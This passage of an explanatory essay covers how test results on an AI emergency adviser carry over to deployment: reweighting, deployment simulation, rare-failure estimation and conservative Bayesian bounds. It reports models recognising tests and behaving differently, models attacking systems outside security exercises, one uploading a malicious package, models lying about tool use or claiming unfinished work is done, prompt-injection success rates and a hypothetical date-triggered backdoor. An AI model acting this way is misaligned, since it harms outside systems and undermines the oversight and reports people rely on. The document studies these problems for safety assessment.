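None of these studies scored a catastrophic decision. The stakes existed only in the prompt, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. A cautious answer is also not necessarily correct. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in a small language model that distinguished high-stakes prompts from low-stakes ones. Strengthening this pattern made the model sound more careful, but when asked whether to take a walk or stretch, the model gave careful advice about buying a laptop. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested accuracy directly by having models bet fictional money on their answers. The models were slightly more accurate when betting,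 but the difference was not statistically significant.

The centre could get more relevant data by rewriting its routine cases to raise the stakes. For example, it could turn an ambulance decision about one patient into a decision about forty, choosing the details so that the right answer stays the same. The panel would have little extra marking to do, and the centre would learn how its own adviser responds to higher stakes in each of the five routine categories. The stakes in these tests would still be lower than those of evacuating a city.

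## What happens to the estimate when deployment differs from testing?

The estimate of 3.4% for evacuations applies to the adviser the panel tested, on cases like those in the test, but the centre wants an estimate for the adviser it will be using next year. A *distribution shift* is a difference between testing and deployment, either in the tasks or in how the system behaves on them.

Four changes are worth separating, because the test record can correct for only one of them.

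| Change | Example for the adviser | Can the test record correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of known categories | More questions from category B | Yes, if the centre knows the new mix |
| New category | Whether to open a dam's floodgates | No |
| Changed failure rate within a category | The developer replaces the language model | No |
| Cases chosen by an adversary | Someone feeds in false river readings | No |

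### Reweighting for a new mix

As in HIP-LLM, the overall failure rate in use is the average of the category rates $p_i$, weighted by each category's share $w_i$ of the judgments in use:

$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

In testing, categories A to E made up 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the routine judgments, and the adviser failed on 3.4% of them. Suppose that in use the shares are 10%, 50%, 10%, 20% and 10%. The failure rate becomes

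$$0.1(1.0) + 0.5(8.5) + 0.1(2.5) + 0.2(6.0) + 0.1(2.0) = 6.0\%.$$

An equivalent method gives each scored judgment a weight of $w_i/t_i$, where $t_i$ is the category's share of the test. Each judgment in B then counts 2.5 times and each one in A counts 0.25 times, so the 34 failures in 1,000 judgments count as 60. The estimate becomes less precise because half the weight now falls on 200 judgments. Its standard error rises from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, and the 1,000 judgments give only about as much precision as 550 drawn from the new mix.

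Reweighting does not change the evacuation estimate, because F is a single category and its prior already counts A to E equally. If the centre expected more chemical fires and fewer floods than among the eight scored cases, it could reweight within F, but the result would still be zero because the observed rate is zero for both.

### Why the other changes are harder

For a new category, $t_i$ is zero, so the weight $w_i/t_i$ is undefined. Suppose a tenth of the adviser's work will be a kind of judgment that nobody has scored, and the rest follows the new mix above. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5.4%, if the adviser never errs on the new work, to 15.4%, if it always does. Using the hierarchical model's prior mean of 4% for the new work gives 5.8% overall, but that estimate relies entirely on assuming that the new category is exchangeable with the old ones.

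*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same limit for driverless cars. A crash rate applies to the places, roads and weather in which the cars have driven, and extending it to other conditions requires more evidence.

A changed failure rate within a category is a different problem, because the test record contains no information about it at all. Let Γ be the factor by which moving from testing to use multiplies the adviser's odds of failure on evacuations. The probability of the test record is still

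$$P(\text{record} \mid p, \Gamma) = p^{r}(1-p)^{m-r},$$

with no Γ on the right-hand side. Unless the centre already thought that Γ and $p$ were related, its posterior for Γ is the same as its prior. Statisticians say that Γ is *not identified*. A thousand more test cases would pin down $p$ and leave Γ exactly as uncertain as before.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that two accounts of something hidden cannot be told apart by collecting more observations if both imply the same distribution of those observations. A prior can still be used to choose one, but the choice then comes from the prior rather than the data.

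Outcomes from actual use would identify Γ. With a 15% failure rate on real evacuations, the adviser would have a 73% chance of making at least one error in the next eight, compared with 24% if the rate were 3.4%. But the centre would have to score every evacuation decision, including decisions to stay put. Lin and colleagues point out that American crash reports for automated vehicles count incidents without the miles driven, so a company with more cars can look more dangerous because it drives more. A log of complaints about the adviser would similarly omit the total number of decisions.

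Test results can't be reweighted to match an adversary's mix of cases, because that mix isn't fixed. The adversary chooses cases according to where the system fails. Even an adversary who doesn't know where it fails is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each set of false river readings had an independent 3.4% chance of producing bad advice, 20 attempts would have about an even chance of producing it at least once.

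OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's resistance to some attacks as a function of the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model passes at $n$ attempts only if it withstands all of them. On another test, with malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would have succeeded at least once 98% of the time before and would still do so 19% of the time now. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, so these figures may understate their chances.

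### How much worse could the adviser be in use?

Although the centre can't estimate Γ from its tests, it can work out how much Γ would matter. If the odds of failure go up by a factor of Γ, a failure probability of $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{\Gamma p}{1 - p + \Gamma p}.$$

| Γ | Estimate for F | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3.4% | 8% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 15% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 21% |
| 5 | 15% | 30% |
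| 10 | 26% | 47% |

If the odds may be up to five times higher in use, the 3.4% becomes about 15%, and the upper bound rises to 30%. That is almost the 31% that the centre had from eight evacuations before it pooled anything. (The 31% assumed no shift either. With a factor of five it would be 69%.)

Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether a proposed action is justified across the range of values the evidence allows. If the centre requires only that the estimated failure rate be below 10%, its decision to use the adviser holds for any Γ up to 3.1. If it requires the upper bound to be below 10%, the decision holds only up to 1.3, which allows for hardly any change.

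OpenAI's chatbot provides some evidence on whether a factor of five is plausible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often successive versions misbehaved in real conversations. Hateful content appeared in 11 replies per 100,000 with GPT-5, 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the change in the natural log of the rate from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 averaged 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the effect of an update on evacuations were one more draw from that distribution, Γ would have a 95% chance of being between about a quarter and five.

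This again assumes exchangeability, here between kinds of chatbot misbehaviour and evacuation advice, and some of the spread is noise from small counts. But a factor of five doesn't look too extreme for a worst case. A small change in the instructions can matter more than a new model. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out, a 34-fold difference in odds.

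### Simulating a deployment before it happens

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast such changes before a model's release. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has these steps:

1. Take a uniform sample of recent real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
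4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It included 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories at each of three updates from GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. The categories ranged from disallowed sexual content to lying about the results of a search.

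On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates that followed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

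Predicting the direction of change is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13, so the methods differed on only five cases. (Over all the categories, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.)

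Three of the five cases involved extremist content. None of the models produced any on the difficult prompts, while the rate in real use rose 18-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5 and then rose more than fivefold. Those rates come from very small counts, but the clean test results clearly didn't show what was happening in use.

The simulation did not do better overall than the assumption of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 on the planned test). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate really changed, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

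| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. The forecast was worst for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate rose, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

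Only the first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 was registered before the model's release. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered a revised set after release but before looking at the outcomes. The original set did not significantly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The revised set did, though the evidence weakened to p = 0.047 after the researchers fixed an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were.

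### Where the forecasts went wrong

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. This splits each error into two factors. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate in use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

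The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, since both the model and the conversations are correct. The two effects can partly cancel.

Differences between the test and deployment environments caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the test replies with different software from the live product, a practice they have since changed. This is encouraging for the method, but it also means a model can behave very differently in a test built from real conversations because of a detail the test's builders thought harmless.

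The age of the conversations also affected the accuracy of the estimates. Estimates from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions confuse that comparison.

For the emergency centre, a similar simulation would be useful whenever the developer updates the adviser. The centre would lose the old answers but keep the 1,008 stored cases. The new version could answer all of them, and the panel would have to mark the new answers. If the new version also got the eight evacuations right, the upper bound from F alone would again be 31%.

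A simulation can't find failures on cases that the old records don't contain. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance of missing it is about 90%). Their search of 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if the search never missed a kind that appeared ten times or more. OpenAI also says in its summary that the method is limited to risks above a certain frequency in current traffic.

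### When a model can recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results a poor guide to deployment even if the cases are identical. If the adviser can tell a real flood from a test and behaves differently, the ninth evacuation is no longer exchangeable with the first eight.

Suppose the adviser takes a case for a test with probability $q_T$ in testing and $q_U$ in real use. It fails with probability $a$ when it takes the case for a test and $b$ when it doesn't. Then

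$$p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}} = (q_T - q_U)(b - a).$$

The gap between failure rates in testing and in use is large only if the adviser can distinguish tests from real cases and behaves differently in each. For example, an adviser might recognise 90% of tests, mistake 10% of real cases for tests, and fail in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 15% of the others. It would then fail 2.4% of the time in testing and 13.6% in use, so the odds of failure would be more than six times higher in use. It would have an 82% chance of completing eight test cases without a failure.

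There is plenty of evidence for the first condition. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models also distinguishes tests from real use.

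Williams and colleagues got a starker result with GPT-5.2. When asked directly, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its judgments seemed to rest on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rates for the simulated conversations were much closer to those for real conversations, within a factor of 2.6.

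That advantage may not last. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's deployment on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Excluding the tasks where either model showed awareness barely changed the comparison, which is somewhat reassuring.

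A model can recognise a test without writing that it does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra and found explicit awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

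Evidence for the second condition, a change in behaviour, is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two contexts, and another in which models' stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. The size of $b - a$ probably differs a lot between models and tasks, so a small gap in one model is weak evidence about the adviser.

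### Mistaking real use for a test

The opposite mistake is possible too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

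The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic took this at face value and attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief, but the later investigation found signs of something worse than a mistake. When researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

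They then replayed a moment just before the model committed to the upload, and edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. Telling it unambiguously that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route. So a model's stated belief about whether it is being tested can be a poor guide to its behaviour, and the centre couldn't estimate $a$ and $b$ for its adviser just by sorting cases by what the adviser wrote.

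Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The rates might therefore be much lower in a real system, or the models might convince themselves that the real system is fake too, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

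None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, so the test record contained no cases of this kind. Such cases were also very rare. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found only the seven runs that made up the four incidents, about one in 69 million, so an average over all the transcripts would have looked excellent.

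Emergency centres hold drills, and an adviser that has mostly seen drills and scored exercises could mistake a real flood for a drill. The centre can't safely test this on evacuations. It could have the panel mark a random sample of the adviser's live routine judgments, without telling the adviser, and compare the failure rates with those in testing. A gap in several categories would be a strong reason to distrust the results from the eight evacuations. If there were no gap, the centre would know that Γ is near 1 for ambulances, but Γ could still be higher for evacuations. In the OpenAI figures, it is near 1 for one kind of behaviour and above 3 for another in the same model.

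## Can rare failures be measured where they are common and extrapolated?

A language model's developer can run it millions of times, but measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 runs is still expensive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating such a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs.

A small test can miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at the least random setting. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

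Several methods test where failures are common, either on harder cases or in an altered version of the model, and then calculate how often failures would occur in normal use.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the same weights as the correction for a new task mix, except that the tester distorts the mix on purpose. Let $w(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in real use and $t(x)$ its probability in the test. If $f(x_i)$ is 1 when the system fails on the $i$th test case and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability is

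$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{w(x_i)}{t(x_i)}.$$

Suppose an AI adviser fails only when a caller gives a location in two conflicting ways. One call in 1,000 is like this, and the adviser gets 20% of them wrong, so its overall failure rate is 0.02%. A test of 1,000 ordinary calls would have an 82% chance of containing no failures. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 calls conflicting ones, there will be about 100 failures. Conflicting calls make up 0.001 of ordinary calls but 0.5 of the test, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02%. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. A test would need about 555,000 ordinary calls to be as precise.

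The estimate is correct on average as long as the test could include every kind of case on which the system fails, but a single test can still be far off. Suppose one call in 5,000 is of a kind that nobody thought of, and the adviser also fails on all of these. The true failure rate is then 0.04%. There is a 90% chance that the other 500 calls in the test include none of them, which leaves the estimate at about 0.02%. If one appears, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.22%.

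Kim and colleagues automated the search for hard cases. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by varying the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their program starts with all versions equally likely, runs the model, and then makes the names and numbers that appeared in failures more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it tests mostly on versions that the model tends to get wrong, and weights the results to account for this.

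This reduced the number of runs needed by up to 156 times, but most reductions were much smaller, and for one problem there was none. It also revealed differences that an ordinary test would miss. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, although both would score above 99.9%.

The method doesn't help much when errors are spread evenly over the cases. It also needs some failures to start from, because the program learns nothing from a round without any. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to estimate, so the reported savings come only from combinations with enough failures.

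### Sampling from an altered model

A tester can also keep the question fixed and change the model. Angell and colleagues sample answers from an altered version that misbehaves more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, calculating both from the models' word-by-word predictions. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

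They then had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The first figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, and it could be too low if the altered model seldom fails in the way the original would. But the general result suggests that an adviser tested on one description of each flood may fail much more often when the same flood is described differently.

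### Following the failure rate along a line

A tester can measure how the failure rate changes as a modified model gets closer to the original, instead of weighting individual answers. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), call their version logit-path extrapolation. They blend a model's predictions with those of a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. They then extend the line to the original model to estimate its failure rate.

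Suppose the failure rate is 20% at six steps from the original, 6.3% at five and 2% at four. Each step divides the rate by about 3.2, so extrapolating four more steps to the original gives 0.02%. But the same three measurements would also fit a rate that only halves in each of the last two steps, which would make the true value 0.05%.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the small model Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times out of 100. They used it to predict which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line is an observed pattern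 that may not hold elsewhere.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get the whole line from one altered version. Let $\alpha$ measure how far a version is from the original, and let $P(\alpha)$ be its failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Differentiating the sum gives

$$\frac{d \log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \text{average over failing answers } y \text{ of } \frac{d \log p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}.$$

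The right-hand side measures how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as $\alpha$ increases, and a program can compute it from the predictions that produced the answer. A single batch of runs therefore gives both the failure rate $\hat P_*$ and the slope $\hat s$. At a distance $\Delta$ from the original, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \hat P_*\, e^{-\hat s \Delta}.$$

With the numbers above, the batch at six steps has a failure rate of 20% and a slope of 1.15, which again gives an estimate of 0.02%. Errors grow with distance, so if the slope is wrong by 0.1, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.8. Curvature matters even more over long distances, because its effect on the log rate over $\Delta$ steps can be as large as $C\Delta^2/2$, where $C$ is the most that the slope changes per step. At six steps, a $C$ of 0.05 could put the estimate off by a factor of 2.5.

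The altered version must fail often enough to measure, but not so often that the line starts to level off. ALE finds a suitable version by measuring how much the altered versions' answers differ from the original's, so only the final batch of about 1,000 runs needs grading.

### How accurate ALE has been

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of the model Qwen3-8B that write short pieces of code. A failure was code with a security flaw, which a program could detect. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts from much larger samples. The rarest failures occurred about once in 100,000 runs.

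The next table compares ALE with importance sampling. The typical error is the median factor by which an estimate differed from the direct count. The spread is the factor by which the ratios of estimate to count vary.

| Method | Single expressions (29 rates): typical error | Spread | Whole functions (12 rates): typical error | Spread | Marked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
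| Importance sampling on the same runs | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling with its own choice of altered version | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

ALE's advantage over the last method is mainly in marking. Including the unmarked runs, it used 69,200 runs, nearly as many.

Importance sampling was slightly better when a failure could take only one form. For whole functions, it was sometimes badly wrong because the altered model hardly ever produced the original's kind of failure. One estimate was about 77 times too low and another 11 times too high, much as in the example with the unexpected calls. ALE also missed on whole functions, with one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. For the low estimate, all eight failures in the direct count came from code that used the safe function but mishandled an error. The altered model's failures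 were mostly of other kinds, so ALE was extrapolating the rate of one mistake largely from the frequency of others.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of altered version. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved one unit further from the original, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. ALE had a typical error of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four versions with the same total number of marked runs. All the tests used short code and fixed prompts, and the 41 comparisons included only failures common enough to appear at least five times in the direct count.

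### Forecasting the riskiest of many queries

ALE estimates the failure rate on a single prompt, but a deployed model receives many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test.

Each query $i$ has some probability $p_i$ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The researchers convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

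$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

About one query in $n$ is as risky as the riskiest of $n$ queries, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives its score, and converting back gives its probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

It follows that $-\log p_n$ is a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by the same factor. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

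| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

One experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that a model would give a specified piece of dangerous information among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. However, the first method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average.

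The straight line holds if the maximum score approaches a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limits in extreme-value theory. The researchers justify this assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly because it worked in their tests. The assumption could easily fail for a particular system. If one query in 50,000 contained a trigger that nearly always caused a failure, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of missing it, and the fitted line would then not reflect it. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

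Angell and colleagues combined such forecasts with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%, but this extrapolates to only a little over twice as many queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on an assumed curve. It uses a Beta distribution of success rates to extrapolate from 100 attacks per request to 1,000.

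### Estimates from a model's internals

All these methods need some failures, or at least measurable probabilities of failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains why they may not be enough, using the example of a model that might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to write news articles that persuade the model of the date. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, hope to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the structure of the network without triggering it.

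The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, and they are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too rare to observe. But this estimate depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If a single cause activates all 20, the probability is 1%.

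ARC's first experiments used language models with one to four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, the researchers used a particular word fragment becoming the model's top prediction, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model about a billion times to find the true probabilities, and gave each estimation method as much computation as about 100,000 runs. Their best method based on the model's internals split the network's final activity into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, turning $n$ runs into $n^2$ artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

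*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later found that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. A new method based on model internals usually did better than ARC's when overestimates and underestimates were about equally serious. When underestimates were much more serious, ARC's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An emergency centre should probably also prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

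ARC has since turned to simpler networks and more theory. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow the approximate distribution of activity from layer to layer instead of running examples through the network. For some computing budgets, their method's error was over 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and it is not yet known whether the approach can be extended to trained networks. In the post *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes a plan to spend the next six months explaining how networks produce their behaviour and using the explanations to detect misalignment.

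### What these methods offer for evacuations

The centre could use ALE when it reruns the adviser on its eight past floods, and a program could check thousands of answers against the panel's decisions. The centre could then learn whether the adviser's chance of error on each flood was one in 100 or one in 100,000. It would need the developer's help, because ALE requires the model's word-by-word predictions and a second version of the model that makes the same mistakes more often.

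These reruns would add no new floods. Even if the adviser had a negligible chance of error on all eight, the 95% upper bound on the share of floods it usually gets wrong would be 31%. Extreme-value theory can't lower this bound, because the forecast is fitted to the ten highest scores and the centre has only eight floods. The centre could invent more floods, but the panel would have to decide the right answer to each, and the invented floods might not resemble real ones.

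To use these methods, the centre would have to assume that the failure rate follows a line beyond the measured range, but not that evacuations are exchangeable with ambulance dispatch. The evidence for the line is ALE's record of 4 large misses in 41, which gives a 95% interval of 3% to 23% for the chance of such a miss. But applying that interval to floods would treat flood advice as exchangeable with short pieces of code.

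The work on school maths problems suggests a use of the centre's existing data that takes less effort. The adviser made 17 errors in category B, and the centre could check what those cases had in common. Suppose 14 of them involved river gauges that disagreed, and the gauges agreed in all eight floods. The clean record would then be very weak evidence about floods with conflicting readings. The centre would also know what kind of case to give the panel next.

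## What can be claimed, and decided, when the prior itself is in doubt?

The estimate of 3.4% for evacuations depends on every detail of the prior Beta(2, 48), including details that nobody at the emergency centre would defend. A manager might accept the prior's implication that the failure rate on evacuations has an 80% chance of being below 6%, and have no opinion about the rest. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) needs only partial beliefs like this one. It considers all priors, of any shape, that agree with what the assessor has stated, and reports the least favourable posterior they produce. HIP-LLM also uses a set of priors but fixes their general shape.

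Bishop and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced the method to check an informal argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The argument was roughly that if experts are fairly confident that the protection software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they can safely treat one in 1,000 as its true failure probability. Bishop and colleagues found that this can be valid, but that without test results the experts need to be 99.91% confident that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

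### Finding the least favourable prior

Suppose the centre states only that it is 80% confident that $p$ is at most 6%. Before it has scored any evacuations, the least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at 6% and the other 20% at 100%. Its mean is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 100% = 24.8%.

An adviser that always fails can't produce a clean record, so after eight clean evacuations the 20% does the most damage somewhere else. Bishop and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior still has only two points. Write $\varepsilon$ for the stated limit (6%) and $\theta$ for the confidence in it (80%). One point stays at $\varepsilon$, and the other moves to the value $z$ that makes the posterior mean as large as possible:

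$$\max_z \; \frac{\theta\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,z(1-z)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-z)^n}.$$

For $n = 8$, the worst $z$ is about 17%, which gives a posterior mean of 6.9%. With a much larger $z$, a clean record would be so unlikely that the 20% would have little effect on the mean, and with a smaller $z$, the 20% would raise the mean less.

The least favourable prior is different if the centre wants to know how confident it can be that $p$ is below some limit $b$. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that after $n$ clean judgments this confidence is at least

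$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n} \qquad (b > \varepsilon).$$

The proof relies on a clean record becoming less likely as $p$ rises. The worst prior therefore puts all of $\theta$ at $\varepsilon$, the highest acceptable failure rate the belief allows, because a clean record is least likely there. It puts the remaining probability just above $b$, where a clean record is more likely than at any higher unacceptable rate. It puts none between $\varepsilon$ and $b$, where it would count in the adviser's favour.

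For $b = 10\%$, the eight evacuations raise the centre's confidence only from 80% to 85%. Confidence reaches 95% at $b = 23\%$. The table shows how the results depend on the belief. The third row's limit is the failure rate in category B, the adviser's worst.

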